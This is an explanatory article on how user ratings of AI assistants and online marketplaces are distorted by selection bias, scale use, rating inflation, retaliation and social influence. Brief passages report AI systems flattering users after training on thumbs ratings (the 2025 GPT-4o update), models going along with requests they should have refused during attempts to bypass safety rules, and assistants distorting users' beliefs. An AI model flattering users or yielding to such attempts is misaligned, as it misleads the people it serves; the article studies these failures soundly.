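# Biases in user feedback and how to design feedback systems around them

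## What a user rating records

User feedback is any signal about a system's output that comes from its users. Shoppers rate sellers with stars, search engines log which results people click, and chat assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Companies use these signals to judge their AI products and to train later versions. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features that generate text or images. They found that 32 asked users for feedback and 8 had no way to give any. The signals cost little to collect and come from people with real needs, but they also depend on many things besides the quality of the output, and some of these consistently bias the results in one direction.

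### From an answer to a click

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant why her spreadsheet formula returns an error. The assistant explains the fault and writes a new formula. She pastes it in, sees a number instead of the error, and clicks the thumbs-up. There are five steps between the assistant's answer and her click.

The product shows a user one answer, from one version of the model, to a question she chose. Her rating records nothing about answers she didn't see, including a better one that the same model might have written on a second try. Ratings also leave out everyone who does not use the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) point out in *Constraining Participation*, a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023, that a person has to ask the system a question before the interface will accept any feedback about it.

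Then she has to notice that she can rate the answer. Of the 78 people in that survey who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, about 35% said they did not know the option existed, which was the most common reason. Placement also affects whether users notice the option. When Frik and colleagues tested designs on 13 eBay users, all of them noticed thumbs icons below the AI's output, but some missed icons that lay on top of a generated image and blended into it. The researchers had asked these people to find a way to report a problem, so users who are busy with something else probably notice less.

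In the third step the user makes a judgement, but it is not always clear what they are judging. Even with a single generated item on the screen, the eBay users disagreed on whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. The user's standard may also differ from the builder's. The woman with the spreadsheet has seen a number appear but has not checked it, so if the new formula skips the last row, she has sincerely approved a wrong answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, also notes that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake.

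Fourth, she decides whether to rate at all, and most people do not. The 372 developers in the Google study sent the assistant about 36,000 messages in nine weeks and used the thumbs on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. The response rate (the share of interactions that receive a rating) was 2% when counted by conversation. It can be higher in customer support. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) found ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who rate differ from those who don't. Microsoft, in its guidance for designers of AI products, warns that users with moderate views may stay silent. Ratings can also miss serious failures. When the researchers gave the eBay users a scenario about harmful output, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, because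 they took the thumbs to be a vote.

Last, she chooses a rating from the scale. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale has only two values, so a user who thinks "it works, though I had to read it twice" and a user who is delighted both give a thumbs-up. Adding more levels does not solve this problem. One of the eBay users complained that five stars had "too many shades of gray". In Potteiger's data, 2,755 of the 3,911 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were fives. The ratings alone do not show whether those customers were very happy or gave a five because nothing went badly wrong.

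### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and paid annotators

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as clicking a rating button, giving a star rating or answering a survey. Implicit feedback is behaviour that someone else interprets as a judgement, such as a click on a search result, an accepted suggestion or a return visit. In chat, much of the implicit feedback is in the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use a scheme with one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and says how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out.

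Implicit feedback covers more interactions than ratings do because users don't have to stop and rate. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But implicit feedback still misses users who leave without replying. About a third of the conversations in the study's data consisted of a single message, so there was no follow-up to classify.

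The larger problem is that an analyst now has to guess what the behaviour meant. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers, gives the example of someone who interacts with content to dismiss it, or out of passing curiosity, and does not want more of the same. Even plain praise can mislead. Liu and colleagues found users thanking a model for going along with requests it should have refused, in some cases as part of an attempt to get round its safety rules.

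Companies also pay annotators to judge answers, usually against supplied criteria, so these judgements depend much less on who notices the rating buttons or feels like clicking them. But annotators are judging answers to someone else's question, and they never find out whether, for example, a suggested formula worked in the user's spreadsheet. Frik and colleagues describe feedback from users as cheaper, closer to the context of use and "potentially more representative" than feedback from trained annotators. It is only potentially more representative because, even if a product's users are the right population to ask, the few who rate may not be typical of them.

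### Why more ratings do not remove a bias

Random error moves results up or down with no preferred direction, while bias moves them the same way each time. Suppose that 80% of interactions are good, and that a company draws *n* of them at random and correctly determines whether each was good. The share of good interactions in the sample will typically differ from 80% by √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), the standard error. That is 4 percentage points for 100 interactions and 0.4 for 10,000, because lucky and unlucky draws cancel more fully in larger samples.

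Now let the procedure also have a bias of size *b*. With *p* for the true share, and as long as the bias is small enough to leave the spread of the results much as it was, the expected squared error is roughly

*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Only the second term contains *n*. More data shrink it towards zero and leave *b*² where it was.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) shows how inaccurate a large but unrepresentative survey can be. A survey that reached people through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination, and by May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The textbook margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.2 points. The survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people, which has a standard error of about 16 points when the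 true share is near one half.

Some errors that look random don't average out as more people rate. Suppose one user in twenty hits the wrong thumb by accident, whatever they think of the answer. If 90% of raters are satisfied, the share of thumbs-up settles at 86%, because more satisfied users than dissatisfied ones make this mistake.

### Y, R and F

Three symbols keep the steps apart. They follow Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, who work at the network company Cisco. For each interaction:

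- **Y** is 1 if the interaction was good and 0 if it was not.
- **R** is 1 if the user rated it and 0 if the user did not.
- **F** is the rating, here 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. It exists only where R = 1.

Write E[ ] for an average and a vertical bar for "among the cases where". A company that averages its thumbs gets E[F | R = 1], the average rating among the interactions that users rated. It wants E[Y], the share of all interactions that were good. The distance between them has two parts:

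E[F | R = 1] − E[Y] = (E[F | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 1]) + (E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y])

The first bracket is measurement error, the difference between an interaction's rating and its quality. It comes from how users judge and how they use the scale. The second bracket is selection bias, which arises because rated interactions differ from unrated ones.

An invented example shows both effects. A product has 10,000 conversations, of which 80% are good. Users rate 1% of the good conversations and 4% of the bad ones, and a quarter of those who rate a bad one have missed the fault.

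| | Conversations | Share rated | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (Y = 1) | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 80 |
| Bad (Y = 0) | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.6% | 160 | 100 |

Only half of the rated conversations were good, so selection alone lowers the figure from 80% to 50%. The 20 mistaken thumbs-up raise it to 62.5%. Because the two errors partly cancel, teaching users to spot faults would push the average rating further below the true 80%.

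Statisticians describe these ratings as missing not at random, meaning that the chance of getting a rating depends on what the rating would have been. The selection part of the error depends on the ratio between the two response rates, here four to one, and not on their level. If a more prominent button doubled both rates, the company would have 320 ratings and the same 62.5%. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. A company has to check this for its own product, and it can't do so by counting thumbs, because the unrated conversations have no F. Correction methods therefore need information from another source.

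### Good for what?

All of this depends on what counts as a "good" answer in the definition of Y. Morandi and Viswanathan set Y to 1 when a human would rate the answer satisfactory. That choice is reasonable, but even a perfect estimate of Y would not show how many of the answers were correct.

The target quantity is what the feedback is supposed to measure. Statisticians usually call it the "estimand". *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article addressed to sociologists, argues that researchers should define it precisely, outside any statistical model, before they estimate anything. Until they have defined it, they can't ask which quantity in the data would be informative about it, or under what assumptions.

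A rating is biased only relative to such a target. If the builder of the chat assistant wants to know whether people enjoyed an answer when they read it, the thumbs-up on the faulty formula is accurate. If the builder wants to know what share of formulas calculate the right result, the same thumbs-up is an error that will recur whenever a mistake is hard to see.

Potteiger describes a support customer who wrote civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5. The customer was polite to the company's staff, but the company had not helped them. Potteiger had a language model read every conversation twice, once for the customer's tone and once to estimate the customer's satisfaction, and the two disagreed in 44% of conversations. Where customers had left a rating, it had a correlation of 0.47 with estimated satisfaction and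 0.36 with tone. Neither correlation is high, but the difference between them is larger than chance would explain. Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis.

A usable target also has a clear unit. The share of *answers* that were correct, the share of *conversations* that solved the problem and the share of *users* who got what they came for are different numbers, and a few heavy users can dominate the first while hardly affecting the last. For the spreadsheet assistant, the target might be the share of all conversations about formulas in a given week in which the formula gave the right result on the user's own data. Thumbs ratings are a rather poor measure of that share.

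### What companies do with the ratings

Microsoft's guidance lists two uses for feedback, evaluating a system and training it. The simplest evaluation is a dashboard that plots the share of thumbs-up by day or by feature, so that staff can investigate a sudden drop. In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests before a release that compare thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Randomisation doesn't make feedback a measure of how much a version helps users, so a version that pleases them more without helping them more can still win.

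Training on feedback usually takes two stages. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the score. They now also rely on material that models generate from written rules of conduct, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback remains central and that most such data capture what people prefer in the short term.

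Bias in user ratings does more damage when the ratings are used to train a model than when they are shown on a dashboard. A person reading the dashboard can allow for the bias, but reinforcement learning favours any answer that scores well, even if it does so only because the raters were mistaken or unusual. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users.

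## Checking who answers and who stays silent

A comparison of two models by their share of thumbs-up ratings includes only users who left a rating. If dissatisfied users are more likely to rate one model than the other, the worse model can get the higher share, even when every rating is honest.

### How a worse model can get the better score

Let *q* be the share of conversations that satisfied the user, *a* the response rate of satisfied users and *b* the response rate of dissatisfied ones. Suppose that satisfied raters always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied raters always click thumbs-down, which sets measurement error aside. Then a share *q*·*a* of all conversations ends with a thumbs-up and a share (1 − *q*)·*b* with a thumbs-down, so the share of positive ratings is

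*q*·*a* / (*q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*)

Suppose two models have 10,000 conversations each. Model A satisfies 90% of its users, and its dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave a rating as its satisfied ones. Model B satisfies 85%, and its dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating as its satisfied ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 9,000 | 8,500 |
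| Thumbs-up (1% of them rate) | 90 | 85 |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of these who rate | 5% | 3% |
| Thumbs-down | 50 | 45 |
| Positive share of ratings | 64% | 65% |

Model A is five percentage points better but scores one point lower. This could easily happen in practice. Perhaps Model A fails rarely but badly, which makes people angry enough to click, while Model B fails by giving vague answers that only mildly disappoint them.

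The effect is easier to see as a ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (*q* / (1 − *q*)) ÷ (*b* / *a*)

Model A has nine satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, and dividing by its *b*/*a* of five gives 1.8 thumbs-up per thumbs-down. Model B has about 5.7 satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, and dividing by its *b*/*a* of three gives 1.9, which puts it ahead of Model A. If both models had the same *b*/*a*, both scores would be too low, but Model A would still come first. The order flips only when Model A's *b*/*a* is more than about 1.6 times Model B's. For a team choosing between versions, a difference in *b*/*a* between them therefore matters more than a large *b*/*a*.

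Collecting more ratings makes the wrong answer more certain. With 1,000 ratings per model, Model A would still come out ahead by chance about three times in ten. With 100,000 ratings per model, Model A would almost never come out ahead, and a standard significance test would wrongly indicate that users prefer Model B.

The thumbs don't determine *b*/*a* either. Model A's dashboard shows a thumbs-up on 0.9% of conversations and a thumbs-down on 0.5%. Those figures would result if the model satisfied 90% of users, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users clicked. They would also result if the model satisfied half its users and those click rates were 1.8% and 1%. Without an assumption about the people who did not click, *q* could be anything from 0.9% to 99.5%. When Morandi and Viswanathan tried to recover a known quality score from simulated feedback, the versions of their statistical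 model with only weak assumptions about response rates missed it by 22 to 33 percentage points.

### What the gaps depend on

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) uses the usual three classes for recommendation systems, and they also apply to chat.

Suppose a product randomly chooses which conversations get a rating request, and everyone asked answers. Ratings for the other conversations are then missing completely at random, and the plain average is correct apart from sampling error.

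Suppose that Japanese speakers rate more often than English speakers, but that within each language satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing term which means that whether a rating is missing depends only on things the company has recorded, here the language. The overall average may be wrong, but the average within each language is right, so the company can correct the overall average by weighting each language's average by its true share of use.

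Ratings are missing not at random when *a* and *b* differ even among users who look the same in the records. Weighting by language or topic can then remove only part of the error.

Marlin and colleagues tested which case applied to LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service where listeners could rate the song that was playing. In August and September 2006 they gave each volunteer ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000 and asked them to rate all ten. They then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had earlier chosen to give songs from that set. The main comparison covered 5,400 listeners with at least ten earlier ratings. Listeners gave four and five stars far less often to the randomly picked songs.

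In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and outside it, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference therefore came mostly from which songs got a rating, not from people being stricter in the survey. Some of that selection happened before listeners decided whether to rate, because LaunchCast used their ratings to choose what to play them. The decision to rate also seemed to depend on how they felt about a song. Among the volunteers, 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. These are self-reports from people who had clicked on a link to join a study about rating music, so they probably rated more than the typical listener did, but the gap between loved and neutral songs is still large enough to take seriously.

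### J-shaped ratings

Product reviews also tend to have few middling ratings. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Over half were five-star reviews, about 20% were one-star, and each rating in between made up roughly 10%. A bar chart of these ratings looks like the letter J. When ratings follow this pattern, an average of three stars usually means that some buyers loved the product, others hated it, and few thought it was average.

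Hu and colleagues gave a music CD to 66 students to see what happens when nearly everyone answers, and 60 reviewed it. The students gave it an average of 3.12 stars, while the same CD averaged 3.54 on Amazon. About 10% of the students chose one or five stars, compared with more than 60% of Amazon's reviewers. The researchers explain the difference by two kinds of selection: people buy music they expect to like, which raises the average, and buyers with moderate opinions don't bother to write reviews. The students had not bought the CD, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, and it covers only one CD. But the students who felt most strongly about their reviews were the most willing to post them on Amazon, which supports the second explanation.

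Chat assistants probably have both kinds of selection. People who find an assistant useless stop opening it, so no later count includes them. Those who find an answer merely adequate have little reason to rate it. Thumbs ratings have no middle option, so a chart of them doesn't show that this second group is missing.

The J-shape is common but not universal. In *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale on over two-thirds of the platforms, but not on a few others, such as RateBeer and MovieLens. Ratings were less extreme on platforms where the typical reviewer rates many items. The same pattern held among reviews of the same restaurants on Yelp, where 57% of the ratings from infrequent reviewers were one or five stars, compared with 36% of those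 from frequent reviewers.

Schoenmueller and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited and others to review one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Only the second group's ratings clustered at the ends of the scale.

A J-shape doesn't prove selection by itself, because customers' experiences might be mostly very good or very bad. Settling the question requires knowing how satisfied the silent customers were. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses such data from a hotel group that ran private satisfaction surveys and also hosted public reviews. Guests with extreme experiences were more likely to post, and very dissatisfied guests were the most likely. The hotel group had also invited a random subset of the survey takers to write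 a review. The invitations made all guests more likely to post, especially those with moderate experiences, so the distribution of public ratings moved closer to that of the private ones.

Yet the public average was still too high, and by the same amount with or without invitations. This can happen even when the unhappiest guests are the most likely to post, if there are few of them and guests with middling opinions rarely post. At a hypothetical hotel, half the guests would give five stars, and 6% of them post a review. Only 3% of guests would give one star, but 10% of them post. Most of the remaining guests would give three or four stars, and few of them post.

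| Private rating | Share of guests | Share who post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% |

The private average is 4.19 and the public one is 4.34. Angry guests post at the highest rate, but they are so few that the missing threes and fours affect the public average more. So a team can't tell whether its average is too low or too high just from knowing that its unhappiest users are the most vocal.

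### What silence means

On eBay, a missing rating is a bad sign. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) builds on a finding by the economists Nosko and Tadelis that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, which makes *b* smaller than *a* in the formula. If 90% of buyers are satisfied and they are three times as likely to leave a rating as the others, 96% of the ratings are positive and most of the bad experiences go unrated.

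Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those with no feedback. In the formula's terms, this gives *q*·*a*, which ranks sellers correctly if satisfied buyers respond at the same rate for every seller. The same measure would have ranked the two invented models correctly, at 0.90% for Model A and 0.85% for Model B. But it also falls when a redesign makes the button harder to find, and it can't be used to estimate how many users are satisfied.

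Buyers and sellers may also hold back criticism for social reasons that don't arise with software. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin note in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (2019) that on platforms where the two sides rate each other, such as Airbnb, nearly all the extreme ratings are positive. A chat assistant does not rate its users. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that chat users follow the reverse of the eBay pattern.

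People may also stay silent because they forget. Brandes and colleagues propose that customers with moderate experiences drop out of the pool of possible reviewers sooner than those with extreme ones, perhaps because a dull holiday is less memorable. They tested this with a European travel site that emailed customers a reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip, with the day assigned at random. Customers who had received the reminder wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews than customers who were the same number of days past their trip but hadn't yet received it. The researchers' model predicts that a reminder would instead raise the share of extreme reviews if people with moderate views stayed silent only because they had little to gain from posting. Evidently, some silent customers had an opinion and were willing to give it when asked.

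A user who closes a chat window may have found the answer, given up, or been called to a meeting. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system in which a small language model learns from users' reactions while it works. The instructions for scoring those reactions treat silence and "moving on without a word" as unclear, along with sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort. This avoids mistaking silence for praise or blame, but selection bias remains because the system learns only from people who reacted clearly.

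Whether silent users come back can hint at whether they were satisfied. In the Google study of a coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were less likely to return in the next four, though the correlation was only 0.15. A team could similarly compare return rates after rated and unrated conversations. If users return after an unrated conversation about as often as after a thumbs-up, and much more often than after a thumbs-down, most of the silence probably doesn't reflect dissatisfaction. This test is weak for products that people have little choice about using, since a developer may return to a disappointing assistant because it is the only one available at work.

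### How few chat users rate, and who they are

Few first-hand figures exist for chat assistants. The Google study's response rate, 0.6% of replies, comes from a sample that excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests and so leaned towards regular users. The study covers one tool inside one company, so the figure can't be used to estimate the response rate of a consumer app.

Written reactions are more common than thumbs in that study, but they also have a selection problem. About 7% of the developers' messages were negative and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that users often have to write again to get a bad answer fixed but don't need to reply to a good one. This means *b*/*a* is probably high for written reactions, so a team that replaces thumbs with tone analysis may get more data but also a larger bias.

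Morandi and Viswanathan cite one deployed system where only 34% of ratings were positive although the estimated quality was 83%. If selection explained the whole gap, dissatisfied users must have been between nine and ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The 83% comes from their own correction method, described in an earlier filing, so the example shows how large the bias might be but doesn't establish its actual size.

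There is even less evidence on how chat raters differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that these became more common in user feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Most of the increase came after May 2025, around the release of two new models. The researchers do not attribute the increase to the models, partly because the mix of people who submit feedback may have changed over the same period. Any company that tracks its ratings over time faces the same uncertainty, and can reduce it by checking who its raters are.

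### Checks a team can run

The simplest check is to compute the response rate each month for each topic, type of user and language. This requires no judgement of quality, because the company already knows how many conversations and ratings each group had. Suppose 80% of conversations are in English and users rate 1% of them, while 20% are in Japanese and users rate 4%. Japanese conversations supply half of all ratings. If the product satisfies 90% of English speakers and 70% of Japanese speakers, overall satisfaction is 86%, but the ratings show 80%.

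Morandi and Viswanathan recommend measuring how severe selection is by comparing the highest response rate among topics with the lowest. Response rates for small groups are noisy. At a response rate of 0.6%, a language with 3,600 messages yields about 22 ratings, and chance alone will typically move that number by a fifth. Equal response rates across groups don't rule out selection, since *b* could still be five times *a* within every group.

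The second check compares the thumbs-up and thumbs-down per 1,000 conversations separately across versions of a model. If the response rates *a* and *b* stay the same, a better version gets more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. Model A gets 9.0 thumbs-up and 5.0 thumbs-down per 1,000, and Model B gets 8.5 and 4.5. Apart from chance, Model A can get more of both only if the response rates differ. Chance could easily produce this pattern over 10,000 conversations, but is very unlikely to over a million. The check misses cases where the response rates change but the two counts still move in opposite directions.

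A team should also find out what share of its ratings comes from its most active raters. In the Google data, the roughly 200 ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent opinions. Suppose 20 people supply 400 of a product's 1,000 ratings, half of them positive, while another 600 people rate once each, and 80% of those ratings are positive. Overall, 68% of ratings are positive, but giving each person equal weight raises the figure to 79%. The second figure describes users instead of conversations, but a gap that wide shows how much 20 people affect the overall result.

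The team need not discard its heavy raters. Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive* reports that Schoenmueller and colleagues want platforms to give frequent reviewers more weight because they are less selective about what they review. That advice makes sense for restaurants, where a frequent reviewer covers many places. A developer who rates every answer about one programming language is equally unselective but represents hardly any other users, so it is worth checking what heavy raters use the product for before changing their weight.

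The most informative check is a short survey of conversations drawn at random, because it estimates the share of all users who are satisfied, which thumbs alone can't show. If 1,000 users of Model A answer and 90% of them are satisfied, the team can put 90% and the 64% from its thumbs into the formula and solve for *b*/*a*, which comes to five. Sampling error leaves a range of roughly four to six. The team can then repeat the survey for Model B to see whether the ratio is the same. Both estimates assume that nearly everyone in the sample answers, or at least that those who refuse are no less satisfied than the rest, which depends on the survey's design.

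Selection may not explain the whole gap between survey answers and thumbs ratings. *The Platform Matters*, a comparison of hotel guests' survey answers with their posted reviews, found less selection bias among TripAdvisor's users, but guests with negative survey answers posted more positive ratings than those answers implied. The team can separate selection from differences in how people use the buttons by looking at users who gave both a thumb and a survey answer, as Marlin and colleagues did with listeners who had rated the same song twice. If these users give the same verdict in both, the gap comes from who clicked. If their verdicts differ, at least part of the gap comes from how people use the buttons.

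## Checking how people use the rating scale

A survey of randomly chosen users reaches people who don't usually leave feedback, but it helps only if they report what they think. Some people inflate a rating to spare the feelings of the person they are rating, or because that person could retaliate. Others are influenced by ratings they have already seen. People also use the scale differently, so one person may give four stars where another with the same opinion gives three. These are all measurement errors, so they remain even if everyone answers.

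### Sparing the person being rated

The best evidence that ratings can gradually diverge from opinions comes from a large online marketplace for freelance work, where employers rate workers from one to five stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with five stars rose from 33% to 85%.

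The ratings might have risen because the workers got better. To separate real improvement from rating inflation (a rise in average ratings without a matching rise in quality), the researchers used the comments that employers wrote next to the stars as a second measure of their satisfaction. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in early 2006 to 4.86 in early 2016, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the later comments. So 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%, came from employers giving more stars for the same opinion. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

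This method assumes that the words kept their meaning. If employers also became more generous with written praise, inflation explains more than 68% of the rise. An earlier version of the work, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed "at least 35-45%" of the rise to lower standards, so the estimate also depends on the analysis. Either figure would make five-star ratings from 2007 and 2016 hard to compare.

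The marketplace also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave the worker more than four stars. Almost nobody praised a worker in private but gave a bad public rating, which would also have happened if employers were clicking carelessly.

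Filippas and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. An employer who has had a bad experience gets a benefit *b* from reporting it honestly, such as the satisfaction of warning others. The bad rating costs the worker an amount Δ*w* in future pay, and the employer bears a fraction *c* of that cost, as guilt or as trouble with an angry worker. The employer reports the bad experience only if

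*b* > *c* × Δ*w*

How much a bad rating hurts a worker depends on how other employers rate. Suppose half the workers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the values the researchers use to illustrate the model. If all employers are honest, the next employer can expect good work 68% of the time from a worker whose last rating was good and 32% of the time from one whose last rating was bad. If almost all unhappy employers give good ratings anyway, the first figure falls to 50%, because a good rating now carries almost no information, while the second stays at 32%. A bad rating still hurts the worker, but the penalty shrinks from 36 points to 18, which is why rating inflation in this model slows and levels off. On a five-star scale, ratings can also rise because a four starts to look like a complaint once most workers have fives, so employers who mean "fine" move up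 to five.

In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private scores, the marketplace began publishing each worker's average. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that workers could not tell who had given each one. The private scores, by then on a scale from 0 to 10, immediately began to rise relative to the scores predicted from the written comments. The average increase was 0.13 points, about 8% of a standard deviation. In the researchers' preferred analysis, the increase was 0.07 points at first and grew by 0.01 a month, reaching about 0.2 after a year.

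Fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain this rise, because the workers couldn't identify the employer. The researchers conclude that many employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. They also mention that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private score mattered. Under either explanation, the private question worked better while the answers had no consequences for the worker, and hiding the rater's name did not preserve that advantage.

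### Fear of retaliation

Until 2007, eBay let the buyer and the seller rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, and after about three days if it was positive.

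The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. A correlation alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because a bad transaction can leave both sides unhappy. But a shared bad experience should produce about the same correlation whichever side rates first, so the difference suggests that some sellers were retaliating.

Retaliation was rare. When both sides rated, both left a bad rating less than 1.2% of the time. But the threat of retaliation did more damage than you would expect from so few cases, because it led buyers to stay silent or wait for the seller to rate first. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, while two-thirds of eBay's rated members had a perfect record.

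Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. Sellers chose what quality to deliver, and buyers saw each seller's past ratings before they bid. The first group used eBay's existing system. The second used a "double-blind" system, in which neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. The third used the existing system, but buyers could add a detailed rating that the seller could not answer.

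| | Existing system | Double-blind | Added one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency | – | 16% | 27% |

Both remedies made a good score more informative, but only the 27% gain in efficiency was statistically significant. The double-blind system also has a drawback, because traders can no longer use a positive rating to prompt one in return. The results were similar when the freelance site RentACoder went double-blind in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21 and coders received fewer ratings, but the average rating did not change significantly.

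eBay chose the one-sided rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now score the item's description, the seller's communication, the shipping time and the shipping charges from one to five, and eBay showed sellers only averages over at least ten ratings. This protected critics almost completely. When a buyer left a negative public rating, the seller retaliated 47% of the time. When a buyer left a positive public rating but gave the lowest detailed scores, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time. The old public rating hardly changed, however, and some buyers hid their criticism behind it. Among those whose detailed scores averaged one, about 15% also left a positive public rating.

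In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. According to Filippas and colleagues, research by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl found that ratings then became more informative and buyers more satisfied. Such a ban keeps sellers from retaliating with bad ratings, but it also prevents honest warnings about bad buyers. It doesn't stop buyers from rating sellers too generously out of sympathy.

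Airbnb tested a double-blind review system in a large randomised experiment. Before 2014, it published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it. In the new version, described in Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, both reviews stayed hidden until guest and host had each submitted theirs, or until two weeks after checkout. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found less retaliation, lower ratings and, unlike at RentACoder, more reviews. They think people wrote reviews partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written.

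Hiding each review for two weeks had little effect on ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite a reduction in five-star ratings of only 1.2%. The delay stops the host from responding to a review in kind, but the guest still knows that the review will affect the host's business. Fradkin's *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, published in Platform Papers, also reports that the researchers could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. In a separate Airbnb study, incentives to review produced reviews that were more negative but less closely related to quality. A lower average after a team changes its rating form therefore does not necessarily mean that the ratings have become more accurate.

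### The influence of earlier ratings

People often see other people's ratings before they give their own. The influence of those ratings is hard to measure because good items get good ratings anyway, so early and late ratings would agree even if nobody saw the earlier ones.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on 101,281 comments (UPI, 2013) at a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave each new comment an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. Random assignment made the three groups equally good on average, so any later difference between them came from that single vote.

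The artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 50 of every 1,000 readers would have upvoted a comment anyway, 66 would do so after the artificial upvote. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users voted to correct them. The upvote's effect varied by topic and by the readers' relationship to the commenter.

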